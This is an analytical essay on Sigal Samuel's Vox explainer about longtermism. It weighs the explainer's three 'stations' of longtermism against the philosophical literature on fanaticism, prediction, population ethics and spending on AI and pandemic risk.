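# Sigal Samuel's Vox explainer on longtermism, "Effective altruism's most controversial idea"

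## What does the article say, and does it describe longtermism accurately?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others most. It began in the late 2000s with a focus on global poverty and health. Its members compared charities by measured results and gave to the best, such as those that prevent malaria or give cash to people in extreme poverty. Over the next decade, some of the movement's philosophers extended this reasoning to future people. They argued that if people in distant countries matter as much as people nearby, people in distant centuries may matter as much too, and there could be vastly more of them. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of EA's founders, proposed the name "longtermism" in 2017. The word now means the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority today.

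Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its long-term potential. Engineered pandemics and AI systems at odds with human goals are among their top concerns. People in the movement call the older causes "near-termist" because they help people or animals alive now or soon.

By 2022 the newer wing had become visible to outsiders. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) recounts that Carrick Flynn ran for office in Oregon that year on longtermist themes and lost the Democratic primary. In August MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a book for general readers. It argues from the premises that future people count, that there could be a lot of them, and that we can make their lives better. MacAskill thinks these premises are uncontroversial, but he writes that taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution",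 aTpassage quoted in the review essay *The New Moral Mathematics*. Elon Musk recommended the book as "a close match for my philosophy".

On 6 September, three weeks after the book came out, Vox published a critical guide to longtermism, *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*. In it, Sigal Samuel (2022) asked whether longtermism should steer the future of humanity. Samuel is a reporter for Future Perfect, a section of Vox partly funded by philanthropy, including, as the article discloses, a grant from a foundation of the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

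### The train and its three stations

Samuel describes three versions of longtermism and compares them to stations on a railway line, where a traveller can get off at any one. Weak longtermism is the view that the long-term future "matters more than we're currently giving it credit for", and that we should do more to help it. Strong longtermism is the view that this future "matters more than anything else", and so has to be "our absolute top priority". Galaxy-brain longtermism, a term Samuel coined, adds that we should take big risks to give humanity a utopian future rather than mere survival.

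Samuel discusses three versions of longtermism in order. The article presents the first, weak longtermism, as common sense: some Indigenous communities weigh how a choice will affect people seven generations on, Wales has a commissioner for future generations, and anyone who worries about how climate change will affect people not yet born is probably a weak longtermist already. Samuel gives three objections to the second version: that chasing tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs is absurd, that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that people in misery need help now. In discussing the third, Samuel criticises the total view, the position in population ethics that adding people with good lives makes the world better, other things equal. The article then turns to an alternative explained by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, worldview diversification, which means splitting a charitable budget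 among moral outlooks by how plausible each is. Samuel ends by asking who has the power to choose which version humanity follows, and devotes much of that part to Carla Cremer, an Oxford scholar who wants the field to become more democratic.

Samuel criticizes both sides of the public debate. Samuel thinks some of the loudest critics attack the weak view, which they probably share, as if it were the strong one. But Samuel also partly excuses them, because longtermists' own arguments lead from each view to the next. A reader who accepts the premises of the weak view has already accepted much of what the extreme view needs. MacAskill said in an interview for the article that the thought of powerful people taking longtermism much further than he intended "terrifies me".

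The train metaphor predates the Vox article. Ajeya Cotra used it in January 2021 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, in the episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The post *When to get off the train to crazy town* quotes the passage. Cotra was describing philosophical arguments that lead somewhere strange and would require you to drop every other goal. In her description, the near-termist says "I'm going to get off the train" before existential risk becomes the only concern, while the longtermist stays on and may face further stops.

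In Cotra's version, longtermism is far down the line, and the sensible early exit comes before it. Samuel puts the whole line inside longtermism, with common sense as the first station. This presents the mild view more favorably than Cotra's image did, but it also makes that view look like the start of a journey, which suits the argument about tracks. In June 2026, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell was still using the image, in *The train to crazy town*, to discuss how people can reason their way to extreme conclusions and yet act with moderation.

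### Weak longtermism and "a key priority"

Samuel writes that MacAskill's book mostly advocates weak longtermism. That is roughly right about which side the book takes. A year earlier, in the discussion under Manheim (2021), *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, MacAskill had written that the book would defend "(non-strong) longtermism", the view that influencing the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time.

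But making the long-term future "a key priority" requires much more than doing "more than we do now". A government that goes from spending nothing on preventing engineered pandemics to spending a million dollars has done what Samuel's weak longtermist wants, without making the long-term future a key priority. For a sense of what that might cost, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours pointed out in the same discussion that MacAskill's colleague Toby Ord has suggested spending about 0.1% of GDP on reducing existential risk. With a world economy of around $100 trillion, that is $100 billion a year.

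The two views also concern different timescales. Someone can care a great deal about climate change in 2100 and have no view about the year 50,000. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) draw this contrast in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume with both supporters and critics among its contributors. They write that familiar calls for long-term thinking cover decades or perhaps a century, while longtermism concerns effects thousands or even millions of years away. In their technical work, Greaves and MacAskill start "the far future" about 100 years after a decision is made, so Samuel's example of a future person, a child born in 2100, would be born in the near future.

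Discounting shows the same gap. Economists often give future well-being less weight purely because it comes later, at a rate of about 1.5% a year. An economist who does this can still believe that governments neglect the future, and so can accept the view at Samuel's first station. But at that rate a life five centuries from now counts for about 1/1,700 of a life today, and MacAskill has said that a definition of longtermism should exclude this kind of discounting.

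Greaves and MacAskill never define a "weak" longtermism. They contrast the strong view with longtermism as such. Before Samuel used the label, a commenter under Manheim's post had used "weak longtermism" for the bare claim that future people matter morally, which is weaker still. MacAskill's first definition of "longtermism", in 2017, was the strong view, that long-run effects are "the most important determinant" of the value of our actions, so critics who take the word to mean the strong view are using its original meaning. He later used the word for a milder position, arguing that most people would find this position attractive, that the strong view seemed unintuitive even to its proponents, and that wide acceptance of the milder position would achieve most of what longtermists hope for.

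### The strong thesis

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, state the thesis with much more care than any one-line version can. *Essays on Longtermism* includes a chapter by them under the same title. The evaluative form, which they call axiological strong longtermism, is about how good our options are. It covers "the most important decision situations facing agents today" and has two clauses:

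- (i) Every option that is near-best overall is also "near-best for the far future."
- (ii) Every such option "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future."

The duty-based form, deontic strong longtermism, holds that far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do. The evaluative form makes the same claim about how good our options are. Their 2019 draft stated the duty more exactly: in a wide class of decisions, the option a person ought to choose is in a fairly small set of options whose foreseeable effects on the very long run are best.

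Samuel's wording, that the future matters most "so" it should be our top priority, conflates the two forms of longtermism. The inference needs an argument, because a person can agree that an outcome would be best but deny any duty to bring it about, citing promises, rights or obligations to family. Greaves and MacAskill therefore argue separately that the duty follows on any plausible moral theory, including theories that reject judging acts by consequences alone.

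The short version also leaves out some limits. For Greaves and MacAskill, the "most important decision situations" are a society or an individual deciding how to spend money with no restriction on the cause, and an individual choosing a career. The thesis is about how valuable options look given the information available at the time of decision, not how they turn out. It is also comparative. Their benchmark for good done in the near future is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. They deny that such benefits are small in absolute terms, but think the available far-future benefits are many times larger. Samuel's phrase "matters more than anything else" suggests a ranking of what people should care about, whereas the thesis is about where resources would do the most expected good.

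Samuel is still right that longtermism has far-reaching implications. Greaves and MacAskill themselves write that much of what we prioritise would change if society adopted it.

### How many future people?

The case for strong longtermism starts from the claim that future people outnumber present ones. Samuel writes that if humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, at least a quadrillion people (10¹⁵) will exist, about 100,000 times the present population, though with 8 billion people alive today the ratio is nearer 125,000. Samuel then supposes that humanity has only a 1% chance of lasting that long. Multiplying by that probability gives an expected 10¹³ future people, still about 1,250 times the number alive now.

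The figures appear to come from Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and if so Samuel has applied the 1% twice. The paper assumes 10 billion people per century for a billion years, or 10⁷ centuries, which gives 10¹⁷ people. A 1% chance of that future gives an expected 10¹⁵ people, so the paper's quadrillion already includes the 1%. The error makes longtermism look a hundred times weaker than it does in the paper, whereas a hostile critic would err in the other direction. Nothing else in the article depends on it.

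A bigger omission comes shortly afterwards, when Samuel describes longtermists as reasoning that impacts on future people matter most because there are far more people to affect in the future. That conclusion does not follow from the number of people alone, and Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that it does. If nobody could help or harm a trillion future people, their existence would not be a reason to act differently. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called the population argument a "plausibility argument" and said its main shortcoming was that it leaves open whether anyone can influence the far future.

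The longer the expected future, the weaker a long-run effect can be, on average over time, and still outweigh a short-run one. Greaves and MacAskill write the difference in expected value between two actions as t·ΔS + (T − t)·ΔL, where t is the length of the short run, T is the length of the whole future, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences the choice makes per unit of time during and after the short run. A 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected future of 10 million years, which is 100,000 times as long as a short run of 100 years. A long-run effect then outweighs the short-run effect even if, averaged over time, it is only slightly more than 1/100,000 as strong.

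The malaria benchmark illustrates the same point in dollars. At $4,000 a life, $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives in expectation. If survival is worth 10¹⁵ expected lives, $100 spent on preventing extinction matches the nets by cutting the risk by one part in forty quadrillion. It is hard to imagine a programme too weak to achieve a reduction that small, or how anyone could check that it had.

The revised 2021 paper includes larger numbers. Its scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Greaves and MacAskill observe that the largest scenario a person gives any credence to tends to largely determine their estimate. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Samuel's quadrillion is therefore low for this literature,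 and readers of her article would not learn how much the later estimates depend on humans or digital minds spreading through the galaxy.

### The passage about tie-breakers

Samuel's strongest evidence of what strong longtermism implies is a passage that Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2019 and removed in their June 2021 revision. In it, they wrote that when we evaluate actions, we can often begin by ignoring all the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers." When Samuel asked why they had removed it, MacAskill said they feared it was "misleading" to the public. Samuel responds that the passage captures the argument's logical conclusion.

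Samuel's reading of the thesis is the stronger one in this exchange, because the 2021 version keeps the earlier idea in milder language. Clause (i) requires every near-best option to be near-best for the far future, and Greaves and MacAskill explain that where the clause holds, one can find the near-best options by looking "in the first instance" only at far-future effects.

MacAskill has a point about how people read "tie-breakers". The word sounds like a verdict on the worth of people alive today, which the paper doesn't give. In the 2021 discussion under Manheim's post, he said that the paper was "really targeted at academic philosophers", that philosophers use such articles to push one argument as far as it will go, and that Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism". He had suggested softening "defend" to "explore the case for". His account of how philosophers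 write is fair, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's introduction, which describes what would change if society adopted the paper's views. MacAskill also told Samuel that he was sympathetic to strong longtermism and thought it was probably right.

The passage stayed in circulation after it was deleted. The 2020 essay *Against longtermism* quoted it and described the strong view as holding that far-future consequences are the only thing we should think about. That description is wrong, and it is a good example of the confusion Samuel complains of. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (June 2026) quoted the passage again in *Eigenism*, from an archived copy of the 2019 paper. Hendrycks proposes an ethics in which we care less about others the less connected they are to us. He argues that we need not treat the flourishing of living people as a mere "tie-breaker" or "bleed the present dry" for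 strangers in the far future.

The 2021 text partly answers the worry that longtermism neglects the present. In it, Greaves and MacAskill count only the far-future benefits that people can attain "without net near-future harm". But this protects people today less than it seems to, because they measure harm against a baseline in which the money is wasted. Moving $1 million from malaria nets to AI safety does no harm on that baseline, even though children die whom the nets would have saved. A critic can therefore make the same complaint against the current wording, and would do better to quote it.

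### Does the three-way division help?

The article helps with the dispute Samuel was addressing in September 2022. Readers were encountering a mild book and a radical paper by the same philosopher, which used nearly the same name for their views, and Samuel explained that the two made different claims. Some longtermists did hold the strong view. When Todd wrote under Manheim's post that nobody says longtermist causes are astronomically more effective than others, another commenter corrected him, saying that a fair minority of longtermists do. A third said he would tentatively accept a factor of about 1,000.

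Samuel's division leaves out people whose views fall between the first two stations. In the same discussion Ord wrote, "I don't think I'm a proponent of strong longtermism at all", and compared his position to environmentalism, which makes the environment a core concern but not the only one. Carl Shulman, whose career has focused on reducing existential risk, described his own views as "regular longtermism", which he said gives good reason for modest sacrifices, far beyond the world's present effort, but not for "extreme fanatical ones". Forum comments are thin evidence about a whole movement, but Ord is one of its best-known longtermists, and MacAskill wrote there that his book would defend much the same position. Samuel's readers would have to place Ord either at the first station, with a view that any supporter of climate policy shares, or at the second, with a view he disowns.

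Galaxy-brain longtermism has a different problem: it isn't just a more extreme form of strong longtermism. Moving from the weak to the strong view raises the priority of the future, while the next step changes the attitude to risk, and the arithmetic of the strong view mostly favours caution. If a billion years are at stake, one extra percentage point of extinction risk is as bad as ten million years of delay, so a strong longtermist who believes the numbers should be extremely patient. Gambling on utopia requires further beliefs, for instance that the future we would get by waiting is poor compared with utopia, or that the chance of utopia will soon disappear. Some technologists may still be tempted. MacAskill told Samuel that he could imagine a certain type of Silicon Valley enthusiast accepting such odds, but he called the view "mistaken", and Samuel names no philosopher who defends it.

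The philosophers Greaves and Tarsney (2023) have since drawn a different distinction in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They ask how many kinds of intervention and how many decisions the case for longtermism covers, and how much of the world's resources it applies to. Someone can believe that the next million dollars of charity should go to preventing extinction but doubt that the next trillion should. Samuel's stations don't distinguish that person from someone who would give the trillion too, although Samuel calls the size of the sacrifice "the key question". MacAskill says on the last page of his book that he doesn't know the answer to that question.

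## Do its objections to longtermism hold up?

Samuel raises three objections to strong longtermism and a fourth to the total view, which the article presents as leading to "galaxy-brain" longtermism. After each of the first two, Samuel adds that longtermists who accept sensible limits end up with something close to weak longtermism.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Samuel thinks this calculation works well in a casino but badly for the far future, and supports the point with a quote from *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya's review of MacAskill's book, without naming him. Setiya imagines a choice between saving a million lives today and cutting the probability of premature extinction by one in a million. He assumes that survival would bring at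 least 8 trillion more people, the total if a population a tenth of today's size lasts another million years. A millionth of 8 trillion is 8 million, so the gamble has eight times the expected value of the rescue, and anyone who maximises expected value must let the million die.

Samuel says the line comes from a critique of strong longtermism. In Setiya's essay, it illustrates utilitarianism, the theory that we must always maximise total expected well-being. Setiya adds that effective altruists need not be utilitarians.

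The example is also milder than the problem philosophers call fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines this as the view that any chance of a good, however small, is better than a modest good for certain if the uncertain good is large enough, though still finite. Someone who ignores all chances below one in a trillion rejects fanaticism but may still have to take Setiya's gamble. To avoid the gamble, Samuel would need to ignore chances as large as one in a million, and people sensibly guard against risks of that size whenever they fasten a seat belt.

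MacAskill instead told Samuel that he wouldn't endorse longtermism if it depended on "vanishingly small probabilities" of enormous payoffs, but he thinks the chances of an AI catastrophe or a terrible pandemic are not tiny. Samuel accepts this "as far as it goes". But a donor needs to know the chance that the donation will prevent a catastrophe, which can be minute even when the catastrophe is likely. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of a donation's effect. He supposes that all human labour over the next thousand years, about 10¹⁶ working hours, could raise our chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A gift of $1 million pays for about 20,000 of those hours, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion. Tarsney also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that $100 billion would raise the chance by one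 percentage point. On that estimate, $1 million raises it by one in 10 million, which is still far below 5%.

MacAskill could reply that donors should think of themselves as a group. On Todd's figures, $100 billion buys a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving humanity. If a hundred million people give $1,000 each, each gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference. If they all ignored such small chances, they would all keep their money, even though their combined gifts would be well worth making. This is a good reply when a small chance is a share of a bigger one, but it doesn't justify a lone donor's gift to a project that will probably never grow.

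Wilkinson defends fanaticism itself, arguing that rejecting it has worse consequences. One of his arguments proceeds by small steps, illustrated here with invented numbers. A 99.9% chance of saving 10 million people seems better than saving a million for certain. If each further step gives up a thousandth of the remaining probability for ten times the payoff, it also seems like an improvement, but after about 13,800 steps the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Anyone who refuses the final gamble must either say which step was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements ends in something better. Wilkinson also argues that theories on which extra lives add less and less value as the total grows avoid fanaticism, but can make today's choice between two charities depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt. He concedes that fanaticism is very counterintuitive,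 but replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

Kowalczyk (2025), in *Saving Fanaticism*, reaches a similar conclusion for rescues. A boat captain can either go to a small island with one inhabitant, which the boat is certain to reach, or try for a large island with four, which it has a one in three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island. Going to the small island gives each of the five people a 3/15 chance of rescue, and trying for the large one gives each a 4/15 chance. The large island is the better choice because it gives everyone better odds. If all lives count equally, learning who is where shouldn't change the answer. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so the large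 island is the better choice whenever its population, multiplied by the chance of reaching it, exceeds the population of the small one.

This argument alone doesn't establish longtermism. Kowalczyk limits it to people who will either live or die, and to what is better rather than what anyone must do. Most of Setiya's 8 trillion people will never exist if humanity dies out, so applying the argument to them also requires some view about the value of creating people. The argument's premises also contradict each other when infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk thinks this shows that "better" has no single precise meaning in such cases.

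He also explains why someone who accepts fanaticism might still distrust particular gambles. Suppose an expert says you have a 1-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion people. If that probability could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so you can't tell whether the gamble beats saving one person for certain. The two estimates of how much $1 million improves humanity's chances of survival differ by a factor of five million.

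Samuel's word "ludicrous" is too strong for a position this hard to avoid. But MacAskill's position isn't stable. He disowned bets of this kind in the interview, but according to *Summary*, a digest of Wilkinson's article, his paper with Greaves suggests that perhaps we should be fanatical after all.

### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

Samuel's second objection is that we can't reliably predict the effects of our actions in one year, let alone a thousand. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are often clueless about whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. They reply that some actions can produce lasting effects, known as lock-in. Samuel's examples are norms on carbon emissions or nuclear bombs and rules for labs that handle dangerous pathogens.

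These examples need more explanation than the article gives. A treaty can lapse in twenty years, and the next government can repeal a laboratory rule. But extinction is permanent, so if a rule prevents a pandemic that would have killed everyone, its effect continues long after the rule is gone. Greaves and Tarsney also make this contrast. They say that extinction has a clear lock-in mechanism, while cultural and institutional improvements lack one, and that people have been competing to influence values and institutions for thousands of years.

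Tarsney tests how well the lock-in reply works when the world keeps changing. Suppose $1 million spent today prevents extinction. The benefit may still end later, because another catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway. It might also end if another intelligent species would have arisen to take our place. He calls the yearly rate of all such events r. If p is the change in the probability of survival and v(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, the expected value of the gift is

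p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by year t. He compares this with spending the $1 million on health in poor countries, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life.

With Tarsney's pessimistic value of p and a civilisation that never leaves the solar system, the gift to prevent extinction is the better choice only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year, which he finds extremely demanding. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, and the gift is better if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, which he thinks plausible but far from obvious. On more generous assumptions, where $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion chance and the future solar system holds a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the gift is still better with r as high as 0.6% a year, even if nobody leaves the solar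 system.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about all these numbers, and the case for longtermism becomes robust, because even a small probability of a huge, stable civilisation dominates the calculation. But the result may depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, so anyone who answers the prediction objection this way has to answer the fanaticism objection again. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal, and that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

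His model deals with effects that fade but not with effects that might be harmful, since he assumes that a donor considering the gift already believes p is positive. That assumption can fail even for work on extinction. Research on detecting asteroids could lead to technology for deflecting them, which someone might use to steer one towards Earth. Faster economic growth might shorten a dangerous period of history, or it might bring powerful AI before the world is ready, and Greaves and Tarsney say they can't tell which effect is larger. This is the part of Samuel's objection that the lock-in reply doesn't answer. It is also a problem for near-termists, because saving a child from malaria has long-run effects that nobody can trace.

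### People who need help now

The third objection is that strong longtermism is unjust to people living in misery today. MacAskill told Samuel that he doesn't simply maximise welfare, and his book says we should respect "moral side-constraints, such as against harming others". On this view, rights limit what we may do to bring about good results. He doesn't think moving some money from present people to longtermist causes violates anyone's rights. Samuel answers that withholding money for health care or housing harms people by omission, and that in a world this rich, both may be basic rights.

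If people do have such rights, though, someone who buys a yacht fails them as much as someone who funds AI safety, and so does a donor who pays for malaria nets instead of housing. The argument shows that rich people owe the poor more, but not that the money should come from spending on future people. That second claim is easier to defend for governments, which have specific duties to their citizens, than for private donors.

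Greaves admits that the choice is hard. She told Samuel that she feels awful when she walks past a homeless person, even though she thinks supporting longtermist causes is right. She said that committing to her own philosophy is "like you're standing on a pin over a chasm", because the effort might achieve nothing when it could have done so much good in the near term.

Hupfer (2025), in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, improves the objection by looking at a long run of choices instead of a single one. She uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures, on which $100 saves 0.025 lives through malaria nets, about 300,000 through asteroid deflection, 200 million through pandemic preparedness and a trillion through preventing an AI takeover. If everyone chose by these figures every time, the poorest people would lose out again and again. Hupfer compares this to a law that doesn't mention a minority but slowly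 moves resources away from it. After ten years, we could reasonably say that the law had seriously harmed that group, even if no single decision had.

She thinks longtermists can't fix this by promising to avoid serious harm. If the ban on harm is absolute, it undermines longtermism by ruling out giving the future repeated priority. If high stakes can override the ban, they always will, because trillions of lives are always at stake. Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, also argue that strong longtermism would permit, and perhaps require, harming people alive now. They conclude that longtermists must weaken the view substantially.

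Hupfer's dilemma is a problem for anyone who takes those dollar figures at face value. But it assumes that the hundredth billion spent on asteroids or pandemics does as much good as the first. If the best opportunities run out quickly, those causes stop being the priority before all the money for helping the poor has gone to them.

The philosopher Emma Curran objects to adding up small benefits across many people. Many people believe that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one death, because each headache gives its sufferer only a weak claim to help. Suppose $1 million protects 250,000 people from malaria and saves 250 of them. It raises each person's chance of survival by one in a thousand. On Tarsney's low estimate, the same sum spent on longtermist work raises each future person's chance of existing by one in 50 trillion. If weak claims can't add up to outweigh strong ones, the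 people at risk of malaria come first, however many future people there are.

This objection challenges the duty but not the claim about value. Greaves and MacAskill say that the duty follows on any plausible moral theory, so a plausible theory that limits adding up benefits across people would be a counterexample. Longtermists can again ask us to assess the whole effort, since on Todd's figures $100 billion gives each future person a one-in-a-hundred better chance. Whether we should judge single gifts or whole programmes is unsettled, and the answer matters as much here as for fanaticism.

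### Making happy people

Samuel's fourth objection is to the total view, which counts adding people with good lives as an improvement. Samuel calls this a category error, arguing that well-being matters because some creature feels it, so it makes no sense to value well-being in the abstract and then create creatures to experience it. The article quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

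The charge of a category error doesn't succeed. Defenders of the total view agree that well-being always belongs to someone, and they think it is good that there should be someone whose life goes well. If a couple know that any child they have will live in agony and die young, almost everyone thinks the suffering is a reason not to have the child, even though the child may never exist. If possible suffering can count against creating a person, it isn't confused to think that possible happiness can count in favour. That view may still be wrong, but showing that it is takes an argument for why the two cases differ.

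Narveson's neutrality has its own problem, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. In his book, MacAskill describes a woman with a vitamin deficiency. If she conceives now, her child will have migraines. If she takes supplements and waits, she will have a different child without migraines. Having the first child seems worse than waiting, yet it harms nobody, because that child would otherwise never have lived. If creating either child is exactly as good as creating none, then the two choices are equally good, which seems false. A defender of neutrality can answer that "neither better nor worse" doesn't mean "equally good", just as a career in music may be neither better nor worse than one in law, even after a small pay rise in one of them. That answer avoids the contradiction but makes Narveson's slogan much more complicated.

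The same problem affects weak longtermism, the article's first station. Climate policy changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy. If we care only about making particular people better off, we struggle to explain why a ruined climate wrongs the child born in 2100 whom Samuel uses to argue for weak longtermism.

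Samuel makes a stronger point in passing. MacAskill writes that our extinction might leave the universe without intelligent life forever, and Samuel asks how he can be so confident. Tarsney's model includes the chance that another civilisation would replace ours, because that would cancel part of the loss. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

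Longtermism doesn't depend entirely on the total view, but the case for it is weaker without it. MacAskill writes that population ethics is the field Derek Parfit founded that "has most shaped my worldview" (quoted in Schliesser 2023, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*). Yet Greaves and MacAskill say that their case for strong longtermism doesn't depend on the total view. Even if we are neutral about creating people, we can try to improve the lives of whoever will exist, for instance by preventing a lasting tyranny or shaping how powerful AI develops. They are right, but without the total view or something like it, preventing extinction loses most of its far-future value, and extinction was their best example of lock-in. They would have to rely more on changing values and institutions, where the evidence of lasting effects is weakest. Giving up the total view also wouldn't solve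 the problem of fanaticism, since Wilkinson shows that it arises for many rival views, including the view that we should maximise average well-being.

### Does the strong view collapse into the weak one?

Samuel's main inference is that if longtermists answer these objections by acting only on risks that aren't tiny, and only where they can foresee lasting good, then "you arrive, in practice, back at weak longtermism". This confuses the number of choices a principle covers with how much it demands in each of them. A doctor may follow the rule "treat the most urgent patient first" only in the emergency room, but the rule is still strict there.

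Thorstad (2025), in *The scope of longtermism*, makes a careful case that the thesis covers few choices. He gives three reasons:

- The probability of a long-run effect may fall faster than its size grows. If an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million, and astronomical effects add almost nothing.
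- Possible good and bad effects may cancel out in expectation when we have little evidence about either.
- People often don't know of the actions that would help the far future most.

Yet Thorstad grants that the far future may have outweighed everything else in one real decision. In the 1990s the US Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, which has since mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for $70 million. Asteroids that large hit Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected strike in the next century would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With 10¹³ future lives at stake, the lowest estimate he cites, he puts the cost at about $7 per expected life saved.

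That figure appears to omit the 1-in-6,000 chance of a strike. Including that chance raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, roughly ten times that of malaria nets, even if detection always prevented extinction. With the 10¹⁵ expected lives in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper, the survey would cost $420 per life, far less than nets. Thorstad's example can therefore work, but not with the lowest estimate of future lives.

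Greaves and Tarsney describe a "minimal" longtermism that fits this pattern. On this view, philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. It doesn't cover everyday choices such as what to eat, or how a transport minister should run the buses, since the minister can't spend the bus budget on AI safety. But for a donor with unrestricted money, it may be as demanding as strong longtermism. A weak longtermist with $1 million can split it between malaria nets and pandemic prevention and feel that both matter. If preventing pandemics does ten times as much good per dollar, and $1 million is too little to change that, then by the strong longtermist's reasoning, all of it should go to pandemic prevention.

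For society as a whole, the answer depends on how fast the returns fall as spending rises. Greaves and Tarsney use a simple model in which the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. They assume that the world now spends about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of its income, on existential risk. If an extra dollar at that level does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best level of spending is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave each person about $3,570 a year to live on.

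At ten to one, Samuel is largely right about public budgets. The world would spend about 250 times as much on these risks as it does now, but more than 99% of its income would still go to other things, and plenty of weak longtermists could support that. At ten thousand to one, strong longtermism remains distinct from weak longtermism, and Hupfer's fear of a general neglect of the present looks justified. Greaves and Tarsney report that longtermists hold views at both ends of this range and that the evidence allows reasonable people to do so. But they think a world that gave up health care and the arts to fight extinction would be unlikely to last, because people would burn out or rebel.

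## What does it say about AI, money and who decides?

Much of the money that longtermists want the world to spend on existential risk would go to work on AI. Samuel introduces the subject through Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which treats AI and engineered pathogens as the gravest dangers. Ord put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 and of engineered pandemics doing so at 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. A donor who accepts that ranking and the arithmetic of strong longtermism may stop buying malaria nets and start funding AI safety researchers. Samuel worries that money will move this way, but grants that effective altruists had long spent far more on global health than on AI safety.

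### AI risk with and without longtermism

MacAskill told Samuel that AI researchers expect AI to surpass human intelligence within decades and see a 5% chance of this ending in existential catastrophe. He said this makes you more likely to die from AI than in a car crash. Samuel doesn't name the survey, but it was probably one of a series by Katja Grace and colleagues. In both 2016 and 2022, their median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their 2024 survey covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics. Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Answers in this series have varied with the wording of the question, so the 5% and 10% figures don't prove that researchers' worry has doubled.

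The car crash comparison roughly works. Road crashes cause about 2% of deaths worldwide, so a 5% risk is larger if the catastrophe comes in your lifetime and kills you. But it is an odd argument for a longtermist, because someone who fears dying in an AI disaster doesn't need to care about the distant future to want to prevent one.

Ajeya Cotra had reached the same conclusion. She told Samuel that she had felt "a little bit bullied" by the argument for putting future people first. She made AI risk her main research focus anyway, because she came to think that the chance of extinction was not trivial. She also came to think that AGI (AI with human-level problem-solving ability) could arrive as soon as 2040, a year most people alive today could expect to see.

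People who ignore future generations can also support spending on AI safety, but only if they think money makes a fairly large difference to the risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. To match the 250 lives that $1 million spent on malaria nets would save, the same sum spent on AI safety has to cut the risk by about 1 in 32 million. Benjamin Todd's estimate, which is for existential risk in general, is a cut of 1 in 10 million, about three times what is needed. Tarsney's pessimistic estimate, 1 in 50 trillion, is more than a million times too small. Someone who also counts 10¹⁵ expected future lives needs a cut of only 1 in 4 trillion.

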